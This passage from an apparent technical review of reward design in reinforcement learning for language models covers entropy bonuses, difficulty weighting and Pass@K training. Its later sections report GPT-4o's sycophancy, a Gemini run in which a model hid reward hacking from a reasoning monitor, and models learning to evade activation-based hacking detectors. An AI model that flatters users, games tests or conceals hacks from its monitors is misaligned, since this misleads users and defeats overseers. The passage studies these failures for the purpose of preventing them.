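Cheng and colleagues also report longer answers with more self-checking and no increase in repetition, but one of their examples shows why this need not mean better reasoning. The problem asks for the sum of the squares of a list of positive integers. The list must add up to 30, its only most frequent number must be 9, and its median must be a whole number that is not in the list. The model trained with the bonus wrote 3,023 tokens, tried lists of several lengths and settled on 1, 1, 2, 7, 9 and 10. Its answer, 236, is correct, but the list is invalid because its most frequent number is 1 and its median is 4.5. A valid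 list is 5, 7, 9 and 9, whose squares also sum to 236. The checker would reward this response, and the bonus would strengthen the uncertain tokens in an invalid argument.

### Rewarding the words themselves

The entropy bonus gives the model no reason to steer towards uncertain passages, because the extra advantage at one token does not count towards the tokens that led there. A reward for words associated with reasoning lacks this protection. Chen and colleagues tried one on a model that already wrote long solutions. They counted "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively" in each response and added

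$$\frac{\min(n,20)}{20}$$

to a correctness reward of 1 or −1, where $n$ is the count. A correct answer with 20 such words earned 2, and one with none earned 1. For wrong answers the rewards were 0 and −1. Under GRPO, a group of wrong answers would then favour whichever contained the most of these words, up to the limit of 20.

*Reasoning with Exploration* cites the earlier report by Chen and colleagues as a case of reward hacking in which the model learned to repeat reasoning words without really reasoning. The earlier report only partly supports this description. Chen and colleagues introduced the limit of 20 to prevent such repetition, and their warning about reward hacking concerns attempts to lengthen reasoning in general. They tried several ways of encouraging longer responses, and rewarding reasoning words was the only one that did not appear to reduce accuracy. Daixuan Cheng, first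 author on *Reasoning with Exploration*, also co-wrote the earlier report and may have seen unpublished runs.

### Methods that treat uncertainty differently

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Thinker*, agree with Cheng and colleagues about wrong answers but reverse the sign for correct ones. They reason that hesitation in a correct answer wastes tokens, while hesitation in a wrong one marks a place where the model should try something else. Their method, Conditional Entropy Shaping, changes the advantage of the most uncertain tokens:

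$$A'_t=\begin{cases}A-\beta H_t & \text{in a correct answer,}\\ A+\beta H_t & \text{in a wrong answer.}\end{cases}$$

The method changes at most 1 percent of a response's tokens, and the share depends on how many answers in the group are correct. If three quarters are correct and each answer is 4,000 tokens long, it changes 30 tokens in a correct answer and 10 in a wrong one. It therefore changes the most tokens in correct answers to easy problems and wrong answers to hard ones.

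The formula has no cap, so a high entropy can reverse the sign of the advantage. Wei and colleagues measure entropy with base-2 logarithms, so the entropy of 2 in the earlier example becomes 2.9. With their $\beta$ of 0.4, an advantage of +1 becomes −0.15, and −1 becomes +0.15. Training would then make that token less likely where it led to a correct answer and more likely where it led to a wrong one.

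They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already wrote long reasoning, on only 2,500 problems. It averaged 72.1 percent accuracy over 12 mathematics benchmarks with 1,965 tokens per response, while DAPO, the variant of GRPO they built on, reached 69.6 percent with 2,376 tokens. Accuracy was 6.7 points higher than DAPO's on AIME 2024 but 5.8 points lower on Minerva Math. In a test on five benchmarks, changing up to 5 percent of the tokens with a $\beta$ of 1 brought accuracy below DAPO's.

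Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Wei and colleagues keep the entropy in the gradient, so their method regularises entropy directly, lowering it in correct answers and raising it in wrong ones. When they detached the entropy from the gradient, accuracy dropped to 69.4 percent and responses grew to 2,539 tokens. The benefit seems to come from regularising entropy directly, and the changed advantages alone had no measurable effect.

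LESS, the method proposed in *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration*, adjusts the advantages of confident stretches of text and leaves those of uncertain tokens unchanged. It finds runs of at least a few low-entropy tokens, such as a standard calculation, and counts how many correct and wrong answers in the group contain the same run. A run that appears in three of four correct answers and no wrong answers keeps 75 percent of its advantage, while one that appears in only one of the four keeps 25 percent. If a run appears in both correct and wrong answers, its advantage becomes zero. The same rule reduces the penalty on runs that appear only in wrong answers.

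The LESS formula never raises an advantage above its original value, although the paper describes it as amplifying the confident steps found only in correct answers. Uncertain tokens always keep their full advantage, so they gain relative weight in both correct and wrong answers. LESS raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 45.9 to 47.7 percent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and by 3.3 and 2.0 points on two other Qwen2.5 models. The model also became more consistent, with its score on the worst of 32 attempts at each problem rising from 13.4 to 21.2 percent.

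Like the method of Cheng and colleagues, GTPO favors uncertain tokens, but it compares each token with those at the same position in other answers. In *GTPO and GRPO-S*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a token in a correct answer a larger reward if its entropy is high relative to the other correct answers. For example, if the 50th tokens of three correct answers have entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8, they receive rewards of 1.03, 1.05 and 1.23. In wrong answers, confident tokens receive a heavier penalty, so tokens with entropies of 0.1 and 0.9 in two wrong answers receive −1.18 and −1.02. However, the 50th tokens of two solutions may be largely unrelated, and Tan and colleagues leave open which comparison is best.

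GRPO-S applies the same idea to the average entropy of a whole response. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 28.4 percent after training with GRPO, 34.2 with GTPO and 34.7 with GRPO-S. The standard weight of the entropy term was 0.1 for GTPO and GRPO-S. Raising it to 0.2 clearly reduced the overall performance of GRPO-S, which Tan and colleagues attribute to exploration crowding out the main task.

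| Method | Uncertain tokens in correct answers | Uncertain tokens in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Stronger reward | Weaker penalty |
| GTPO | Stronger reward | Weaker penalty than for confident tokens |
| Conditional Entropy Shaping | Weaker reward, or a penalty | Weaker penalty, or a reward |
| LESS | No change | No change |

### What supports each sign

The main dispute is therefore over whether to reward uncertainty in correct answers. Most of the evidence for doing so comes from Cheng and colleagues and from Tan and colleagues, and other teams have had mixed results with the entropy bonus. The table gives average scores in percent. The scores from *Beyond Entropy* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) are for 16 attempts per problem.

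| Rerun by | Model | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 45.1 |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 42.9 | 41.0 |
| Wei and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.5 | 59.5 |

The clearest gain came outside mathematics. Fan and colleagues trained a model to plan a web search before carrying it out, and its entropy was 0.78 while it planned and 0.32 otherwise. Because each search takes time, they could run only 48 training steps, so a method that helps the model commit to a plan faster may have been especially useful. The largest loss came in the rerun by Xu and colleagues, mostly from two tests of general and scientific knowledge. The CANON experiments include one more rerun.

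Hao and colleagues found that once entropy began to fall, it fell faster with either the entropy bonus or GTPO than with GRPO. Uncertain tokens undergo the largest changes in entropy at each update, so giving them extra weight speeds up any rise or fall already under way. This finding weakens the claim that the bonus preserves exploration, but it does not cast doubt on the measured gains in accuracy.

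The evidence for penalising uncertainty in correct answers is no stronger. It comes from one small training run and a replication on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it depends on the direct entropy gradient. Conditional Entropy Shaping and the entropy bonus push uncertain tokens in correct answers in opposite directions, but with the gradient detached they scored 69.4 and 69.3 percent, compared with 69.6 for plain DAPO.

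Differences between the starting models may explain some of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues began with base models that wrote short solutions and had room to explore. Wei and colleagues began with a model that often wrote long reasoning, where removing hesitation could save tokens without losing the correct answer. Nobody has tested both a bonus and a penalty for uncertainty on both kinds of model under otherwise equal conditions.

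Xu and colleagues argue that neither always rewarding nor always penalizing entropy can work, because entropy is equally high when a model explores productively and when it is confused. Using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they instead measured how much each token's probability changed when the model was shown a reference solution. They then had the model generate 16 continuations from each selected token. Where the reference solution had made a token ten times less likely, about 48 percent of the continuations reached the right answer, compared with 57 percent where it had made no difference. Tokens that the reference had made more likely did not lead to higher accuracy, so the signal is better at finding mistakes than good steps.

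Adding this signal to the advantages, with a cap, raised the average score over 16 attempts from 62.5 percent with GRPO to 70.2 percent. In the same comparison, a method that rewarded low entropy everywhere scored 62.4 percent, and the entropy bonus scored 59.5 percent. Xu and colleagues' signal requires a worked solution for every training problem, whereas entropy can be computed for each token the model writes without extra data.

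## Extra weight for hard problems

The share of a group's answers that a checker marks correct shows how hard the problem currently is for the model. DDCA uses this success rate to weaken its length penalty on hard problems. Other methods use it to weight problems in training, usually giving hard ones more weight. Favouring hard problems is also a directional preference, because the designer assumes that progress on them is worth more than the same progress on easy ones.

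### Training for one success in K attempts

The assumption makes sense when users can make several attempts and check them. For example, a programmer with automatic tests can have a model write eight versions of a function and keep one that passes. What matters then is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. If a single attempt is correct with probability $\rho$, all K attempts fail with probability $(1-\rho)^K$, so

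$$\text{Pass@}K=1-(1-\rho)^K,\qquad \nabla\,\text{Pass@}K=K(1-\rho)^{K-1}\,\nabla\rho.$$

Ordinary training follows the gradient $\nabla\rho$. Training for Pass@K multiplies this gradient by K times the chance that the other K − 1 attempts all fail, because an attempt changes the result only if all the others fail. The table shows this multiplier.

| Chance of a correct answer | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 |
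|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 3.43 | 7.41 |
| 25% | 1 | 1.69 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.06 | below 0.0001 |

The multiplier is never negative, so on any single problem an update that raises Pass@K also raises Pass@1. Yet training for Pass@K sometimes lowers average Pass@1. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) attribute this to all problems sharing the same parameters, which means an update that helps with one problem can hurt on another.

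Suppose a small change to one parameter raises accuracy on an easy problem from 75 to 77 percent and lowers it on a hard one from 5 to 4 percent. Ordinary training makes this change, because average accuracy rises by half a point. Training for Pass@4 gives the hard problem 55 times as much weight as the easy one and makes the opposite change. If that moves accuracy to 73 and 6 percent, average Pass@4 rises by about 1.6 points while average Pass@1 falls by half a point. Barakat and colleagues prove that the two average gradients conflict only if the gradients of the problems that gain weight oppose the average Pass@1 gradient strongly enough, so hard problems that don't interfere with the others cause no such loss.

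### How a weight becomes a different reward

With weights like these, the equivalence that Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved between changed advantages and a changed reward takes a simple form: training maximises some function $F(\rho)$ in place of $\rho$. To find the function, let $A^+$ be the advantage of each correct answer in a group and $A^-$ that of each wrong one. In a large group, the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the correct answers approaches $\nabla\rho/\rho$, and over the wrong answers it approaches $-\nabla\rho/(1-\rho)$. Since a share $\rho$ of the answers is correct, the average update is

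$$\rho A^+\frac{\nabla\rho}{\rho}-(1-\rho)A^-\frac{\nabla\rho}{1-\rho}=(A^+-A^-)\,\nabla\rho.$$

The gradient of $F(\rho)$ is $F'(\rho)\nabla\rho$, so $F'(\rho)$ equals the gap between the two advantages. Integrating the gap gives the function that training maximises.

| Method | Gap $A^+-A^-$ | What training maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | $1$ | $\rho$ |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt\rho$ |
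| GRPO times $1-\rho$ | $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\rho}$ | $\arcsin\sqrt\rho+\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$ |
| Dr. GRPO times $K(1-\rho)^{K-1}$ | $K(1-\rho)^{K-1}$ | Pass@K |

A designer can also work in the other direction by choosing a function $F$, differentiating it, evaluating the derivative at the group's observed success rate, and multiplying the Dr. GRPO advantages by the result. This requires changing about one line of existing GRPO code.

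Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, independently derived the arcsine function for GRPO. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves the same result again and adds that real groups only approximate it. When a group has few answers, its observed success rate is noisy, and no weight based on that rate can restore groups that drop out because all their rewards are identical.

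### Multiplying the advantages by the failure rate

A simple way to favour hard problems is to multiply GRPO's advantages by $1-\rho$, the share of wrong answers in the group.

| Success rate | Answer | GRPO | Times $1-\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Correct | 1.73 | 1.30 |
| | Wrong | −0.58 | −0.43 |
| 75% | Correct | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| | Wrong | −1.73 | −0.43 |

Under GRPO, the gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer is 2.31 on both problems. After the multiplication, it is 1.73 on the harder problem and 0.58 on the easier one, so the harder problem counts three times as much. Likewise, the function in the table above increases three times as much when the success rate improves from 20 to 30 percent as when it improves from 70 to 80 percent. GRPO's arcsine function increases by the same amount in both cases.

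The function is still highest at $\rho=1$, so a perfect policy remains the best one. Apart from a constant factor, the multiplier $1-\rho$ is also the Pass@K weight for K = 2. Training for Kimi 1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, applied the same weight by sampling each problem in proportion to $1-\rho$.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues compared this rule with GRPO in a preliminary experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 40 steps on competition problems, with eight answers per problem. A third version blended GRPO with a form of Pass@4 training. The table gives average scores in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

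| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.3 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 72.5 |
| GRPO times $1-\rho$ | 20.5 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 74.4 |
| Blend with Pass@4 | 20.5 | 49.5 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

The extra weight on hard problems lowered Pass@1 slightly and helped only at 128 or more attempts. The gain was small even at 256 attempts, where the model solved two more problems on AIME 2024 and one more on AMC 2023, but one fewer on AIME 2025. In a separate test on arithmetic such as $a\times b+c\times d$, training for a larger K likewise raised scores when the model had many attempts and lowered them when it had few.

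A preference for hard problems can also become too strong. Thrampoulidis and colleagues propose adding $\lambda H(\rho)$ to GRPO's arcsine function, where $\rho$ is the success rate and $H(\rho)=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$ is the entropy of whether an answer is correct, not the entropy of its tokens. They note that for $\lambda$ above roughly 1.5, a perfect success rate may no longer maximise the sum. With $\lambda=2$, the sum peaks at a success rate of about 77 percent. In a group where 90 percent of the answers are correct, their formula multiplies GRPO's advantages by −0.32, so training would penalise correct answers and reinforce wrong ones.

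### Length and entropy terms

The equivalence covers weights that depend only on the success rate and on whether an answer is right. Suppose two policies each solve a problem half the time, one in 500 tokens and the other in 5,000. Any function $F(\rho)$ gives them the same value, but a length penalty does not, so no choice of $F$ can reproduce a term that scores equally correct answers differently.

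Some of these terms still amount to a different reward. If a designer adds $\lambda m(y)$ to the advantage and the metric $m(y)$ depends only on the response, then by the policy-gradient identity the extra part of the update is the gradient of $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[m]$. In large groups, GRPO with a fixed length bonus in the advantage therefore maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt\rho+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[m]$. This argument does not apply when the term depends on the rest of the group, as DDCA's length term does.

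Token-level terms are harder to classify. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave them to future work, citing Cheng and colleagues' entropy bonus as an example. The cap on that bonus makes its size depend on both the token's entropy and the answer's advantage, so it is neither a weight based on the success rate nor a fixed reward for the response.

### Does extra weight on hard problems help?

In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested giving extra weight to hard problems and to easy ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with eight answers per problem. One version multiplied GRPO's advantages by $0.5/\sqrt\rho$, which favours hard problems. The multiplier is 1.41 when one answer in eight is correct and 0.53 when seven are. Another version used $0.5/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which favours easy problems by the same amounts. The table gives Pass@1 and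 Pass@256 in percent.

| Training | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 / 96.3 | 40.6 / 100.0 | 6.1 / 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.5 / 95.0 | 59.2 / 92.5 | 10.3 / 46.7 |
| Favouring easy problems | 77.0 / 95.0 | 61.5 / 95.0 | 9.7 / 46.7 |
| Favouring hard problems | 75.8 / 96.0 | 60.8 / 100.0 | 11.8 / 50.3 |
| Easy first, then hard | 77.8 / 96.0 | 62.3 / 95.0 | 10.9 / 52.3 |

Extra weight on hard problems raised Pass@256 on all three tests, but raised Pass@1 on only two of them. Yu and colleagues conclude that the best weighting depends on how hard the test is. The Pass@1 differences are too small to support much more than this conclusion. On AMC 2023, both versions beat GRPO even though they shift weight in opposite directions, which suggests that chance or some other effect of rescaling accounts for part of the gains.

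The version that favoured easy problems improved fastest early in training, but the one that favoured hard problems ended with more correct answers. Yu and colleagues therefore combined the two weights according to the share of correct answers in the batch. The combined weight favours easy problems when that share is below half and hard problems when it is above half. At a share of 30 percent, a problem with a 25 percent success rate has a multiplier of 0.70 and one with a 75 percent success rate has 0.87. At 70 percent, the two multipliers are reversed. This version had the best Pass@1 on MATH and AMC 2023, but not on AIME 2025. The untrained model already solved 63 percent of the MATH test, so the phase that favoured easy problems may have been short.

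Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, give a different reason for reweighting, arguing that subtracting the group mean misestimates advantages in groups with both correct and wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time and writes eight answers. Measured against the model's true success rate, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.95, but Dr. GRPO gives it 0.83 on average. By the same reasoning, wrong answers to easy problems receive too small a penalty.

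This does not mean that training neglects hard problems. The ratio of 0.83 to 0.95 is 7/8, the constant factor between Dr. GRPO and RLOO. If the average also includes groups with identical rewards, where every advantage is zero, correct and wrong answers receive on average exactly 7/8 of their true advantage on every problem, easy or hard. Yang, Chen and colleagues themselves note that the group mean is unbiased when these groups are included.

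Their remedy, HA-DW, is therefore better understood as another preference about which difficulties to emphasize. It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the model's accuracy. Apart from a constant, it multiplies the advantages of correct answers by $e^{C-\hat\rho}$ and those of wrong answers by $e^{\hat\rho-C}$, where $\hat\rho$ is the group's success rate. With $C=0.5$ and a success rate of 25 percent, GRPO's advantages go from 1.73 and −0.58 to 2.22 and −0.45. At 75 percent, they go from 0.58 and −1.73 to 0.45 and −2.22. The gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers grows from 2.31 to 2.67 in both cases, but stays at 2 when the success rate is 50 percent. HA-DW thus gives more weight to both hard and easy problems, which strengthens the difficulty bias that Liu and colleagues removed from GRPO.

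HA-DW nevertheless improved the average score in every tested combination of three models and three algorithms. With GRPO, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.5 to 48.7 percent for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 49.6 to 52.5 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 25.7 to 27.1 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the 4B model's results hardly changed on the easier levels and rose by 3.4 percent on the two hardest. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed value of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave averages of 47.8 to 48.1 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on tracking the model's progress.

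### Different weights for correct and wrong answers

HA-DW also changes the balance between correct and wrong answers. Under GRPO, the positive advantages in a group have the same total magnitude as the negative ones. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues broke this balance by multiplying or dividing the advantages of correct answers by 10. The scores are again Pass@1 and Pass@256.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 |
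|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.5 / 95.0 | 10.3 / 46.7 |
| Correct answers times 10 | 75.5 / 93.2 | 9.7 / 40.0 |
| Correct answers divided by 10 | 77.2 / 97.0 | 10.8 / 60.0 |

The AMC 2023 scores printed for the first of these changes match those of GRPO at all nine values of K, probably because of a copying error, so they cannot be used to evaluate the change.

Reducing the advantage given to correct answers raised Pass@256 on AIME 2025 by 13 points, far more than favouring hard problems did, even though it shifts weight towards easier problems. When correct answers get a tenth of their usual advantage, the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers is 0.75 at a success rate of 25 percent and 1.79 at 75 percent. Training for Pass@K shifts weight towards harder problems, so the function $F(\rho)$ cannot explain the 13-point gain.

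Yu and colleagues offer another explanation. In a simplified model where every possible response has its own adjustable score, an update raises the scores of all unsampled responses whenever the group's advantages sum to less than zero. They interpret this as an incentive to explore. But it raises the scores of wrong answers as well as correct ones, and the effect largely cancels out over many groups. When half the answers are correct, dividing the correct answers' advantages by 10 is the same as using a baseline of 0.91 instead of 0.5 and multiplying the result by 1.1, and changing the baseline does not alter the average update. The benefit more likely comes from the randomness of individual updates, because weaker reinforcement of correct answers slows the fall in entropy that Hao and colleagues observed. Entropy rose for most of the run that used this weaker reinforcement and fell in the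 other two runs.

The same change made training unstable. In three of ten runs, the number of problems the model could not solve at all rose sharply late in training, and accuracy dropped. Yu and colleagues then multiplied the advantages of correct answers by the batch's average accuracy instead, which weakened them less as the model improved. This version reached similar scores, and none of its ten runs collapsed. If both versions were equally prone to collapse, three collapses in twenty runs would all fall on the first version by chance about one time in ten.

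Training a model on only its correct answers or only its wrong ones does more damage. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried both with three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. With correct answers alone, Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess the final answer without reasoning. With wrong answers alone, it sometimes wrote garbled text, because training kept lowering the probability of likely tokens without reinforcing any others.

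Tang and colleagues also tried less extreme weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 0.2 to 5 times the usual value. The results depended mainly on the ratio between the two weights, so doubling the weight of correct answers had much the same effect as halving that of wrong ones. Giving correct answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best on the validation problems, a much milder imbalance than the factor of 10 that led to collapses.

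Their own method, A3PO, gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in correct answers and to likely tokens in wrong answers. Both changes raise entropy, as expected from the probability threshold of Hao and colleagues. The table compares A3PO with W-REINFORCE, an earlier method that gives correct answers less weight as a whole. Scores are averages over three benchmarks in mathematics, one in science and one in programming.

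| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.0 | 42.5 | 58.9 |
| DAPO | 36.3 | 44.1 | 60.1 |
| W-REINFORCE | 37.4 | 45.3 | 60.9 |
| A3PO | 40.4 | 48.7 | 63.4 |

Weighting whole answers improved on DAPO by about one point, while weighting selected tokens improved on it by three to five points. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 48.3 percent on the mathematics benchmarks without either token weight, 50.8 percent with either one alone, and 53.2 percent with both. A3PO gradually returns the extra weights to normal during training, because Tang and colleagues found that keeping them for too long could make performance collapse. When they left the weights constant, the average was 51.8 percent.

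## Reward terms meant to improve a model's conduct

Developers want models to be honest and helpful and to respect the rules of a task, but no checker can verify these qualities as directly as it can verify the answer to a mathematics problem. Developers therefore reward or penalise something measurable that usually accompanies the quality, such as a user's approval. As with length and entropy terms, they assume that pushing the measure in one direction improves the model. Mistakes in this assumption are harder to notice here than on mathematics problems, where a checker records the fall in accuracy. OpenAI and Google have both described such mistakes in their own training.

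### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

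OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, on the assumption that answers with more approval are better. OpenAI still considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

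The update also changed the model's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an accurate but unwelcome answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and three separate changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.08. The accurate answer still leads by 0.12 with one change and by 0.04 with two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.04. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and separate tests would not reveal this reversal.

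OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Its account doesn't include the reward weights or results for the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the signal.

The tests before release did not detect the problem. Scores on OpenAI's fixed test sets for mathematics, programming, chat and personality generally looked good, but no test used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. However, the company judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. A model trained to get good ratings should do well on that test whether or not its answers have improved.

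Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because user results were positive, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be a better measure, but rewarding it still assumes that more approval means better answers.

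### A penalty that covered the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts are ways to earn the reward without properly solving the task. Penalizing what the model writes about shortcuts improves its conduct only if the model also takes fewer shortcuts when it mentions them less.

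The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

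The 61 percent fall is in how often certain terms appeared, and the number of openly discussed shortcuts may have fallen much less. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, as the features associated with them did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the model's text would fall from 89 to 80, or about 10 percent, while the number not mentioned would rise from 11 to 46. A developer who counted hacking-related terms would have seen a large improvement even though shortcuts had become more common.

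In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning, and hack-related statements stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the 26 percent rise in reward hacking, because reinforcement learning can make reward hacking more common even without a penalty on the reasoning. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

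### Penalties based on detectors

A penalty can also depend on the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built detectors that use these activations and penalised the tokens that the detectors flagged. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, to solve programming problems. A test program scored each solution, but it had known flaws that let a solution pass without solving the problem. The model's instructions described these flaws and prohibited exploiting them.

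The model almost never used the flaws before training, but it used them often after 360 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, because a wrong solution that exploited one could still earn the reward.

To build their detectors, Ustaomeroglu and Qu had a separate language model write example solutions: some exploited a flaw, some considered doing so but then solved the problem honestly, and some never considered it. They fed these texts to the untrained model, recorded its activations, and built three detectors from the recordings.

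The simplest detector, called difference of means, subtracts the average activations for honest text from the average for hacking text. The result is a direction, and a token scores highly if its activations lie far along it. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The most elaborate detector, Representational Effective Theory (RET), is a small network that also takes the preceding tokens into account. It compresses the activations into a few numbers whose current values should predict their next ones, and it is trained so that one of these numbers indicates hacking.

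RET detected hacking most accurately. Given one hacking token and one ordinary token from the trained model's responses, it scored the hacking token higher 99.5 percent of the time. In a test on 553 whole responses, it flagged every response that fixed rules had labelled as hacked, along with 14 others. A language model judge found passages related to hacking in ten of those 14. In one of the ten, the model chose an exploit in its reasoning, but its response ended before it submitted any code.

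The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning with a detector's verdict in the reward:

$$\tilde r=r+\Delta r,$$

where $r$ is the original reward and $\Delta r$ is the adjustment. Each flagged token receives a penalty, and a heavily flagged response also loses its reward for passing the tests. The term treats whatever the detector flags as bad, so it depends on the detector leaving ordinary text alone.

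The table illustrates the difference with a group of four responses, of which two pass the tests by exploiting a flaw, one passes honestly and one fails honestly. It omits the penalties on single tokens and shows advantages computed as in Dr. GRPO.

| Response | Test reward | No detector | Accurate detector | Detector that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hacked solution | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
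| Honest, passes | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Honest, fails | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |

Without a detector, training reinforces the hacked solutions as strongly as the honest one. An accurate detector leaves only the honest solution with a positive advantage. A detector that flags everything removes the reward from all four responses, so the policy no longer learns which of them solved the problem. The token penalties remain and discourage ordinary text.

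The difference-of-means detector came close to this last case. It also flagged ordinary text, and its run stopped at step 90 after the reward fell to zero.

The other two detectors worked well. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model with each of them for 720 steps, twice the original length, because earlier work had found that unwanted behaviour could return when such training continued. Hacking stayed near zero across three random seeds for each detector, but became common without a detector. The model trained with the RET penalty also passed the tests honestly on more new problems than the untrained model or the model trained without a detector. The linear probe gave similar results.

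RET's greater accuracy therefore brought no measurable advantage in training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu acknowledge this and note that both penalties suppressed hacking almost completely, leaving nothing for a better detector to improve. A detector apparently has to be accurate enough to avoid penalizing ordinary text, and a linear probe met that requirement in this environment.

Adding a detector's score directly to the training loss, instead of the reward, can make the detector stop working. The researchers tried this, with gradients passing through the frozen detector into the language model. By step 720, known hacking responses no longer triggered the detectors' original alarms when the researchers fed them through the trained models. After training with RET in the reward, RET still caught nearly all of the same responses. A penalty in the loss trains the model's parameters to lower the detector's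 score itself, which can change the activations without changing the behaviour they used to indicate, whereas a detector in the reward only supplies a number.

The detector can also work without further training. The hacking-prone model exploited a flaw in 24 of 64 problems. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then adjusted its activations during generation whenever RET's score exceeded 0.5. Hacked solutions fell to zero and honest passes rose from 12 to 14, but more responses ended without an answer.

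These results come from one model and one programming environment, and the detectors' developers knew in advance which flaws the model might exploit. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had not tracked it in the tests it used to approve releases.

### Finding biases in a learned reward model

In the detector experiments, the basic reward came from a program that ran tests. For open-ended requests, developers usually train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Such a model can learn preferences that nobody chose. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues looked for these preferences in five reward models and tried to remove them without retraining (*One Bias After Another*, 2026). Four were recent and among the best available, and the fifth was an older model based on a network called DeBERTa.

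To test for a length bias, Fein and colleagues took questions from GSM8K and generated three answers to each: a wrong one, a concise correct one and a wordy correct one. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the wordy correct ones 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy.

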